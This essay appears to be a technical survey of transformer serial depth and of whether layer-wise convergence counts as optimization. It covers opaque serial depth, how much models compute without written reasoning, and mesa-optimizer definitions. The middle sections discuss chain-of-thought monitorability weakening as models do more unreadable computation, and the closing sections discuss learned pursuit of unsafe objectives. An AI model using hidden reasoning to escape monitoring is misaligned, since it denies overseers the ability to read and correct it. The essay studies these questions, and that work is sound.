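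TC0 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. Besides ordinary logic gates, the circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1, and a gate can take any number of inputs. At the stated precision, such circuits can do the additions, multiplications and averages of one transformer layer in constant depth, so they can also compute a fixed number of layers in constant depth.

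TC0 includes multiplying long numbers, sorting a list, and the prefix-sum task from the puzzle experiments, since a circuit can count all the ones in parallel and check whether the total is odd. It probably excludes tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups, where the network reads a long list of swaps between pairs of cups and has to say where the ball ends up. Constant-depth threshold circuits could solve this task for every length only if they could do everything that logarithmic-depth circuits can. Most complexity theorists doubt that they can, but nobody has disproved it.

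If the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, the network can track the cups. It merges neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then merges pairs of rearrangements, and so on, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers of logarithmic depth can recognize all regular languages, a class of problems that includes the cups, and can decide whether two points in a network of links are connected. Under standard conjectures, no fixed depth is enough for either task. The paper also reports that, for regular languages, the depth required in theory closely matches the depth at which training succeeds. Looped models can provide the extra depth without adding weights.

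These theorems compare growth rates, so they don't set a limit for a particular model at a particular length. A million tokens is only about 20 doublings of a single token. Even at a few layers per doubling, a network with 100 layers could in principle track the cups through any text of that length.

Doubling fails when there are too many possible states for a network to store a jump for each. Five cups have only 120 arrangements, so a network can easily store where each one leads, but a program with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give the example of planning in Markov decision processes, where each action changes the state with some probability. Under widely believed conjectures, an ordinary program can solve these problems in reasonable time but no circuit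 of logarithmic depth can. Adding more layers of the usual kind helps little with such problems, and the network needs some way to run for longer.

### Serial depth and written reasoning

Language models can do more computation in sequence by writing out intermediate tokens. Inside an ordinary transformer, information can move to a later layer or a later token, but never to an earlier layer. A result that first appears in layer 20 can influence later positions only from layer 21 upwards. When the model writes a token, that token enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so all the layers can work on it. A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens before its answer can therefore apply more than 3,000 layers in sequence. A model that follows one pointer per token can follow a chain of any length that fits in its context window.

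Little information passes through this route at each step. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, estimate that the final state holds about 100,000 bits and a token only about 17. Later positions can still read the rest of the state through attention, but they do so at the higher layers.

The written text is also the part of the computation that people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of dependent steps between two readable points. They count operations on at most two numbers rather than layers, because an attention layer involves more sequential steps than a simple linear one. Multiplying takes one step, and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n, because pairs can be added in parallel. A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 9, as its layers contribute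 2, 4 and 3 steps.

Strictly, a function's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it. Only circuits of reasonable size count, because a gigantic lookup table could compute any function in very few steps. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the same outputs gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds from 4,490 steps for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Text length has little effect on these bounds. In the largest model, each doubling of the length adds 20 steps, so a text of 131,072 tokens adds only 340 in total.

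Other designs can have much greater depth, depending partly on which intermediate results people can read. DiffusionGemma writes a block of text at once and revises it over up to 48 steps. If the drafts are readable, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they are not, its depth is up to about 48 times as large, though typical runs stop after 12 to 16 steps.

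The bound for recurrent layers grows with the number of tokens, because each token's state depends on the previous token's state. For some of these layers, the bound overstates the depth needed. Each write in the delta rule, for example, is a linear operation on the memory matrix, so a circuit can merge neighbouring writes in pairs, as with the cup swaps, and the depth grows only with the logarithm of the text length. A memory that is itself a two-layer network has no such general shortcut.

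Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific rule for what counts as readable. Text counts if the model learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if developers have not added new kinds of output or repurposed the tokens as a code for something else. It still counts if later training makes it hard to follow in practice. By this measure, the depth of open-weight models mostly follows their number of layers and has grown slowly. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

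### Whether models use the layers they have

A model may also leave much of its depth unused. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied this in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, mainly with the 70-billion-parameter Llama and ten maths problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the corrections made by all later layers.

Skipping a layer changed the later corrections a good deal if the layer was in the first half of the network but very little if it was in the second half, although the effect on the current prediction was about the same. Skipping a late layer only at earlier positions hardly changed predictions further on in the text. The late layers therefore make useful adjustments to the next-token prediction that depend little on each other. This is close to the refinement view, but only for the second half of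 the network, and it means that few results there build on previous ones.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether harder problems use more layers. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by how much it affected later predictions. This average didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of hops in questions that combine several facts. In an arithmetic example, the model used all the numbers until about the middle of the network, and later steps of the calculation didn't happen in later layers. When they fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow Qwen model and a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that deeper models spread the same computation over more layers.

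The arithmetic result is less surprising given that a network can add several numbers in parallel, without needing a later layer for each. The average layer number is also a coarse measure. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* that Csordás and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of an answer. A written solution divides a hard problem into small steps, so perhaps no single token needs much more depth than a token in the solution to an easy problem.

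Curth and colleagues avoided this by using questions with one-word answers. Each question is a story that gives a chain of 2 to 10 family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and ends just before the word that relates the first person to the last. They tested models from five families, with up to 14 billion weights, and used the logit lens to read the answer at each layer.

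In all the models, the lens began to show family words about two thirds of the way through. In most of the smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In the largest, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, it rose several layers earlier for short chains. The lens can be misleading near the end. Phi-4-Reasoning got up to 50% of the ten-hop stories right at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where its top token was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because they didn't use the prompt format the model was trained on.

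They also changed one relation in a story, which changed the answer, and then restored the original state at a single position and layer. If this brings back the original answer, that state still carries the information about the relation. In longer chains, the models generally started combining information across words at an earlier layer and used more layers to do so. A model could therefore use more layers without finishing any later, which would be hard to detect only from when the answer appears.

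Further training on the family stories made the pattern clearer, especially when nothing was done to preserve the model's general language ability. The number of layers didn't change, so at least some of the unused depth reflects ordinary training, which mostly rewards predicting tokens that don't require a ten-step deduction.

### Shortcuts through a chain

Even a model trained to follow a chain may find a way around most of it. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a three-layer transformer that runs six hidden "thought" steps before answering. It feeds its internal state back in at each step instead of writing words, so it has more serial depth than a single forward pass. The task starts with a number s and repeatedly replaces it with

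s · x + 1 (mod 50),

using a new x each time. "Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 50.

With two or three hops, Liang and Pan could read the intermediate values from the hidden steps. When they copied states from a correct run into a run with a changed input, the right answer often returned, so the model was using those states. With four or more hops, they could read only the last one or two intermediate values.

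Arithmetic modulo 50 makes this shortcut possible. If x is 10, s · x can take only five values, so the result preserves little information about the earlier steps. A model that handles the last few steps well can often do without the rest. When the modulus is prime, multiplying by any x other than zero loses no information, so every earlier input still matters. In tests with a prime modulus, the intermediate values became hard or impossible to read, and accuracy fell. The number of hops in a question is therefore a poor guide to how many steps a network must take to answer it.

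The family stories may allow similar shortcuts. There are only 14 possible answers, and the last person's gender rules out half of them, so a correct answer to a ten-hop story doesn't prove that the model followed all ten hops.

### Training that makes more layers useful

Late layers do little partly because the residual stream grows, so a correction of the same size changes it less. Later layers could compensate by learning larger weights, but weight decay discourages this.

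Vegesna and Dahal report that very deep networks train badly without countermeasures. Every few layers, they normalize the residual stream and add back the output of an earlier block, which is similar to input injection. They also start training with a shallower network and add layers partway through. With a version of the first method, language models of constant width kept improving up to 128 layers. Frontier models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had in 2020.

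With both changes, at a training budget of 10²⁰ operations, standard transformers needed 1.6 times as much computation as the networks to reach the same loss. Vegesna and Dahal project that this factor would grow to 3.1 at 10²⁶ operations, but that extrapolates their trend across six orders of magnitude.

They also report that their networks use more of their depth, measured by the layer at which the logit lens gets close to the final prediction. A network would also score higher on this measure if it just converted its prediction into output coordinates later, so the improvement in loss is better evidence that the extra layers are useful.

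### How much models solve without writing

Models can now do a lot within a fixed number of layers. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their pretrained base model has lower perplexity. Some architectural changes also helped. They treat this ability as an imperfect sign that a model will be harder to monitor through its written reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports that, in its pre-deployment tests, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

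In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher draganover collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of that post, gives the post's estimate that an internal OpenAI model without visible reasoning can do tasks that take a person about 25 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 15 to 50 minutes.

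The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many serial steps it requires. A person might spend most of the 25 minutes looking things up or checking cases one by one, while a network can recall many facts and check many cases in parallel. An estimate like this can therefore rise without any increase in depth, and that seems to be most of what has happened. If OpenAI's frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, better pretraining has mainly let them do more with a similar number of steps. Earlier models evidently did much less than their layers allowed.

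GPT-6 Astra may be a partial exception. According to draganover, it is reportedly a looped transformer, and Barlark's summary places it about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend of earlier models on one benchmark. Loops could explain this, since even doubling the depth would help with questions that require looking up facts in sequence. But Astra presumably differs from its predecessors in many other ways. A clearer test would be to train two models to the same perplexity, one with loops and one without, and compare what they can solve without writing out intermediate steps.

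## Whether convergence over layers is optimization or only the computing of a function

Extra layers or loops give a network more steps, and in some networks those steps bring the state closer to an answer. Whether that counts as optimization depends on the definition. AI alignment researchers mainly use two definitions, and several of the networks above count as optimizing under one but not the other.

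### Two definitions

In 2020 Alex Flint proposed the term *optimizing system* for a system that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations into a much smaller set of target configurations, even if it is disturbed on the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a building crew together with its materials both qualify. A satellite doesn't, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

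Flint's first example is a program that computes √2. It starts with the guess x = 1 and repeatedly takes a small gradient step on (x² − 2)²:

x → x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2).

If someone overwrites x while the program is running, later steps correct the change and the program still reaches the same answer. Most software doesn't recover this way. Overwriting a variable in a web server would probably crash it or produce a wrong result.

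Flint counts every number the computer can store as a valid starting point, but some of them don't lead to √2. At 0 the gradient is zero, so the program stops. From 20 it overshoots and ends at −√2, and from 23 each step overshoots by more than the last. The range of starting points that do lead to √2 is still vast compared with the target.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned Flint's as another approach.

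Both definitions exclude a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle. Hubinger and colleagues exclude it because it runs no search, although its designer did. Flint excludes it because a water molecule that gets outside has no tendency to return.

Neither definition implies the other. A tree regrows after losing a branch, so it is an optimizing system, but it doesn't search. A network could list 50 chess moves in one layer, score them all in the next and output the best one in a third. That network searches, but it isn't an optimizing system, because its state doesn't converge and no later layer would correct a wrong score.

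Flint lists a feed-forward network that identifies faces as an AI system that is not an optimizing system, and Hubinger and colleagues likewise say that image classifiers generally don't optimize. But a classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. If that counted as a search, every classifier would be an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. To exclude classifiers, the definition must require that the scores in a search measure how well each option meets some objective, and don't just represent the network's answer.

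### Selection and control

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argued that "optimization" covers two kinds of process. A selection process, such as simulated annealing, builds a candidate, gets feedback on it and tries another, and only its final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path and can't undo a move. Hubinger and colleagues cover only selection. Demski thought this restriction "isn't obviously right", because it leaves out thermostats and plants, which pursue targets without searching.

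Like a thermostat, a puzzle solver with input injection keeps adjusting its state towards a target, which the puzzle determines. But only its final answer matters, which is typical of selection. A test-time training layer evaluates its memory with an explicit loss, as a selection process would, but every write matters, as in control, because the network uses that memory for every token's output. Demski says that the distinction between selection and control is a cluster of differences without a precise formal statement, and that it may separate two kinds of analysis better than two kinds of object.

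### The cases side by side

The table applies the three tests of convergence to each kind of network, along with the comparison of options that a search requires.

| Network | Settles | Recovers | Stated quantity falls | Compares options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No fixed point | Not shown | Loss, on average | No sign |
| Language model | The prediction often does, the state need not | Partly | Loss of the decoded prediction, on average | No clear sign |
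| Chess network | No | Not shown | Errors in play, on average | Possibly, between lines of play |
| Path-independent puzzle solver | Yes, at a point or in a small cycle | Yes, even after a reset | Open squares in some mazes; loss in sudden drops on Sudoku | No sign |
| Equilibrium model | Yes, if the solver succeeds | Yes, if the solver always reaches the same point | The gap, if the block is a contraction | Only if built to minimize an objective |
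| Looped language model | In most tested designs | Little tested | Errors on tasks, up to a limit | No sign |
| Test-time training layer | No, because new text keeps arriving | Partly, as old errors fade | Inner loss, on average | Adjusts one candidate by its gradient |

Path-independent solvers fit Flint's definition best. Equilibrium models and looped models that settle may fit it too, depending on how wide a range of states leads to the same result.

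Test-time training layers come closest to meeting the search-based definition. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as a search, and they cite a planning network with built-in gradient descent as a learned system that performs optimization. But designers deliberately build the search into these layers, whereas the main worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization* is a search that training produces without designers intending it. The objective is only partly designed, since designers choose the form of the inner loss but training sets the matrices that determine what the layer has to recall.

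The chess network is the most interesting candidate for a search that nobody designed, because it looks ahead and there is some evidence that it considers alternative lines. Nobody has shown that it scores those lines by an objective and picks the best.

### The case for calling it optimization

The path-independent maze solvers have every property that made Flint's square-root program unusual. They recovered when Bansal and colleagues wiped or replaced their state, and extra steps let them solve larger mazes.

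These solvers are also retargetable, another property Flint uses to describe optimizing systems. A system is retargetable if a tiny change can give it a new target while it remains an optimizing system. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no tiny change makes a ball roll to a different valley. In a solver with input injection, the puzzle has the same role as those memory cells, because changing a few squares of the maze changes the state the network approaches without changing its weights.

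This also answers part of a reviewer's objection on the Alignment Forum. The reviewer argued that an optimizing system is just what mathematicians call an attractor, and that the definition leaves out how an agent can learn to steer many environments without knowing in advance which one it will face. A maze solver does at least handle many mazes with one rule, although it retains no knowledge of them.

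Calling the process optimization also makes its result easier to predict. In *Optimization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) describes optimization as a way of viewing processes whose outcomes are easy to predict if we suppose that something forced them towards a target. For example, someone who knows the solution to a maze can predict a reliable solver's final output without knowing its initial state or following its steps.

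### The case for "only a function"

The strongest argument on the other side is that any function can be turned into an optimizing system. Let g be any function of the input x, and let a program repeatedly apply the rule

z → g(x).

This rule overwrites z with the answer at every step, so it is a contraction with c = 0. It reaches its target in one step from any start and corrects any change to z in another step. One reader of Flint's essay raised the simplest case, a program that keeps setting a variable to zero. Huginn's second failed training run was similar, since its block learned to ignore its incoming state. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on agent foundations, accepts simple attractors as optimizers but calls them "boring".

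We can distinguish such a rule from real refinement by checking whether a better start saves work. The averaging rule for √2 needs one fewer step when it starts from 1.5 instead of 1, but the overwriting rule takes one step from any starting point. Attractor Models pass this check to some extent, because they predicted text much better when the solver started from the backbone's guess than when it started from zero.

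A second argument is that iteration is often unnecessary. The single-number equilibrium model z = wz + x has the solution x/(1 − w), which takes one subtraction and one division instead of a solver. After training, the backbone of an Attractor Model predicts almost as well without the solver. A commenter on Flint's essay described a program that finds the minimum of a convex function by solving algebraically for the point where the gradient is zero. The program seems to optimize, yet it never moves a candidate towards a target. Flint called this "a fascinating case".

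That example is a problem for Flint's definition, but the fact that a network computes a function isn't. A chess engine that searches to a fixed depth also computes a function, from positions to moves. Both definitions concern the process that produces the output, and Hubinger and colleagues say that input-output behaviour doesn't determine whether a system is an optimizer. Two processes can compute the same function but respond differently to interference. With w = 0.5 and x = 1, both the solver and the division give 2. The solver still reaches 2 if someone changes its current state, but the division gives 1.67 if someone changes the intermediate value 1 − w from 0.5 to 0.6.

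This difference can matter in normal use. Computers rarely corrupt their own memory, but a network's own early mistakes can have the same effect as outside interference. A solver that guesses a wrong digit at step 5, for example, needs to recover from it in later steps. Huginn also starts every pass from a random state, so it needs some robustness to its starting point.

The last argument is that a maze solver changes only numbers in memory, not the maze. Even if it is an optimizing system, its target lies entirely inside the computer, so it gives little reason to expect that a network would steer anything in the world.

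Conversely, a component that only computes a function can be part of an optimizing system. A thermostat computes a simple function from temperature to "on" or "off", but the thermostat, heater and room together form an optimizing system. A language model that writes code, runs tests and fixes whatever fails could similarly be part of one, even if no single forward pass converges. Flint's definition would then apply to the model, computer and code as a whole.

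### Some quantity always falls

Optimizers lower a loss or raise a score, but every system that converges has some quantity that falls at every step. Finding such a quantity is therefore not good evidence that a converging system is optimizing.

Aleksandr Lyapunov showed in the 1890s that a fixed point is stable if a quantity now called a Lyapunov function exists for it. For a rule that changes the state in steps, this function must be zero at the fixed point, positive elsewhere nearby, and lower after each step. Other mathematicians later proved converse Lyapunov theorems, which show that such a function exists if nearby states stay close to the fixed point and eventually approach it.

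For a contraction, one is easy to construct. Let p be the fixed point and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on the successive states. Define V as the sum of all the squared distances from here on:

V(x₀) = |x₀ − p|² + |x₁ − p|² + |x₂ − p|² + …

The sum is finite because the distances shrink by at least a constant factor. Starting one step later drops the first term and leaves the rest, so

V(x₁) = V(x₀) − |x₀ − p|².

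V therefore falls at every step until the state reaches p. The construction works whenever the distances eventually shrink fast enough, even if they grow at first. An example is the rule that halves both coordinates of a state and adds ten times the old second coordinate to the first. Its fixed point is (0, 0).

| Step | State | Distance from fixed point | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 297.6 |
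| 1 | (10, 0.5) | 10.01 | 296.6 |
| 2 | (10, 0.25) | 10.00 | 196.4 |
| 3 | (7.5, 0.125) | 7.50 | 96.3 |
| 4 | (5, 0.0625) | 5.00 | 40.1 |

The distance grows tenfold in the first step, but V still falls. We learn nothing new about the rule from this, because V is computed by running the rule to the end and summing over the steps. A Sudoku solver that approaches a stable wrong answer also has a Lyapunov function around that answer.

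The same problem affects goals inferred from behaviour. *Defining optimization* points out that one could describe any process as optimizing for whatever happened. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about the behavioural objective, the goal a system seems to pursue when viewed from outside. For example, a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

The choice of target can be just as arbitrary. One reader of Flint's essay asked about a metal bar, whose temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern. Another pointed out that any system looks like a powerful optimizer if you add dummy variables that it always resets to zero. A residual network that cleared a thousand unused coordinates would recover perfectly from disturbances to them, but this would have no effect on its answers.

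The quantity must therefore come from somewhere other than the dynamics. It can come from the task, such as the number of repeated digits in a Sudoku grid, or from the design, such as the inner loss of a test-time training layer. A decrease in such a quantity is informative because it isn't guaranteed. Even under the averaging rule for √2, the distance of x² from 2 can rise at first. If x starts at 0.1, the next value is 10.05, and the distance rises from 1.99 to 99 before it falls.

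A designer can also force a sensible quantity to fall. *The Given and the Found*, an essay written by Claude Opus 4.7 and posted by lukstafi, gives the example of the Lattice Deduction Transformer, which tracks the digits still possible in each Sudoku cell. Its deduction steps can only remove digits, so the number remaining never rises during deduction. The deductions also have to be sound for the answer to be right, because removing a correct digit would lower the count too.

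### When an update is a gradient step

Gradient descent is a more specific claim than descent, since the correction has to point along the negative gradient of some objective E. For a state with two coordinates, this means

F₁ = −∂E/∂h₁ and F₂ = −∂E/∂h₂.

Differentiating F₁ with respect to h₂ gives −∂²E/∂h₂∂h₁, and differentiating F₂ with respect to h₁ gives −∂²E/∂h₁∂h₂. These are equal because the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth E. With more coordinates, the same holds for every pair, so the Jacobian of F is symmetric. Conversely, if the Jacobian is symmetric everywhere in a region without holes, then F is the negative gradient of some E, and integrating −F along any path gives E up to a constant.

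A feed-forward sublayer shows how strict this condition is. If it computes W₂σ(W₁h), its Jacobian is W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ. Setting W₂ = −W₁ᵀ makes the Jacobian symmetric for every state. Ordinary training learns the two matrices separately, so there is no particular reason for them to satisfy this equation. The measured corrections in Llama were far from symmetric.

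A system can still lower some quantity at every step when its Jacobian is not symmetric. The earlier update that resembled a two-player game does not follow the gradient of any objective. With zero inputs, it moves (z₁, z₂) to (−½z₂, ½z₁). This rotates the state by 90 degrees and halves its length, so the squared length falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step. Methods that rescale the gradient by different amounts in different directions, such as the variant that von Oswald and colleagues matched to deeper transformers, can also have asymmetric Jacobians even though they lower a loss.

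Symmetry doesn't show that the objective is meaningful, either. With a single coordinate, the Jacobian has no pairs of entries to compare, so every smooth correction is a gradient step on some objective. The averaging rule for √2 is a gradient step on x²/4 − log x, though nobody invented the rule to minimize that function. From 0.1, the step is so large that it raises this objective from about 2.3 to 22.9. If a network's Jacobian were symmetric, researchers could recover an objective from the weights, but they would still have to check whether it has anything to do with the task.

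### Whether the definition changes any prediction

Hubinger and colleagues expect a search-based optimizer to keep pursuing its own objective on unfamiliar inputs, because it computes its behaviour from that objective. In their maze example, an agent that learned to look for red things would still find them competently after the doors turned blue.

The maze solver that Knutson and colleagues studied shows that this kind of failure doesn't require a search. In its training mazes, removing dead ends always gave the solution, just as all the doors in the other example were red. The solver still removes dead ends in mazes with loops, where this doesn't work. It pursues the wrong target fairly reliably on unfamiliar inputs, although its known procedure never compares two routes.

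A network that only follows a fixed procedure should fail wherever that procedure fails, while a program that searched for any route to the exit should work whether or not the maze had loops, and could find a route that nobody had shown it. The solver also did worse on mazes with several ways out of the starting point, which suggests that it had learned a procedure suited to its training mazes and had no separate aim to guide it when conditions changed.

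One of Hubinger's co-authors gave a similar reason for focusing on selection in a reply to Demski on the Alignment Forum. Given a very different input, a selector will still pick something that scores well, while a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The co-author had "fairly low confidence" in this argument, and added that a purely behavioural distinction would be better, since harm ultimately comes from behaviour, but that the group had not found one.

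Demski replied that some controllers with a simple objective could be simple themselves. A guided missile can have a model of the world and an explicit target, and calculate its course from a formula without trying alternatives. If training produced a similar controller in a network, a method for detecting or suppressing internal searches that use a lot of computation would miss it.

The definitions also suggest different effects of extra computation. Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* contrasts direct optimizers, which look for the action that scores highest on a specific objective, with amortized ones, which learn a mapping from inputs to solutions. An earlier version, *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022), argues that with enough computation a direct optimizer's behaviour can diverge arbitrarily from its earlier behaviour. Many systems combine the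 two. AlphaGo, for example, searches through moves but judges positions with a learned value function, without playing them out.

A contraction strictly limits how far extra steps can move the state. If c = 0.9 and the last step had length 0.01, all future steps together can move the state by at most 0.09. A search has no such limit, because the next option it examines may be far better than any before it. For example, when its search is allowed to examine enough positions, Leela's full engine finds most of the winning moves that the network alone forgets.

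The recurrent Sudoku solvers fit neither description neatly. In some of them, the state wanders for hundreds of steps and then suddenly reaches the right answer, as it might in a search. But this can happen without the network scoring any alternatives, so extra steps alone don't show that a network is searching. A large late improvement does show that the state was not already close to a fixed point under a strong contraction.

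### Looking for optimizers inside trained networks

The two definitions call for different experiments. Researchers test for convergence by disturbing the state and seeing where it ends up. To test for a search, they would have to locate several candidates and their scores within the network, then show that the scores determine the choice. Changing one candidate's score should then change the output predictably, including in situations that the researchers did not use to find the scores.

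The look-ahead experiments on Leela are a first step towards this. They identify information about future moves and show that it affects the first move, but they don't show that the network compares lines internally. If the network evaluates two lines and chooses the better one, making the worse line appear stronger should make it switch to that line. If it only detects one promising line at a time, the same change might weaken its first choice and leave its general move preferences to determine the move. The steering experiments don't settle this, because a vector that favours bold moves could change the final move preferences without acting through any evaluation.

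Tests for convergence can also miss a search. In the three-layer network that scores 50 moves in parallel, each layer does a different job, and the output may be unreadable until the last layer. The logit lens would then show no gradual improvement, and removing the scoring layer would ruin the result. Under the refinement view, this network would look less like an optimizer than a network that slowly settles on an answer would.

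A forum comment on *Selection vs Control* proposed that anything that searches internally is also an optimizing system in Flint's sense. Another commenter objected that a search works within its own model of the world and may optimize nothing outside that model if the model is wrong. The first commenter replied that the variables inside the program would still converge on a good value. This reply holds for iterative searches but not for the parallel one, where a disturbance to the scores passes directly to the output.

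For alignment, the harder question is where a network's apparent aims come from. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, a 2026 forum post, separates behaviour guided by predictions towards an outcome from behaviour selected because it led to that outcome. The two can look alike in usual circumstances. Training selects weights for low loss, so even a network without any internal search can seem to be aiming at good answers. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that their underlying concern is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for this.
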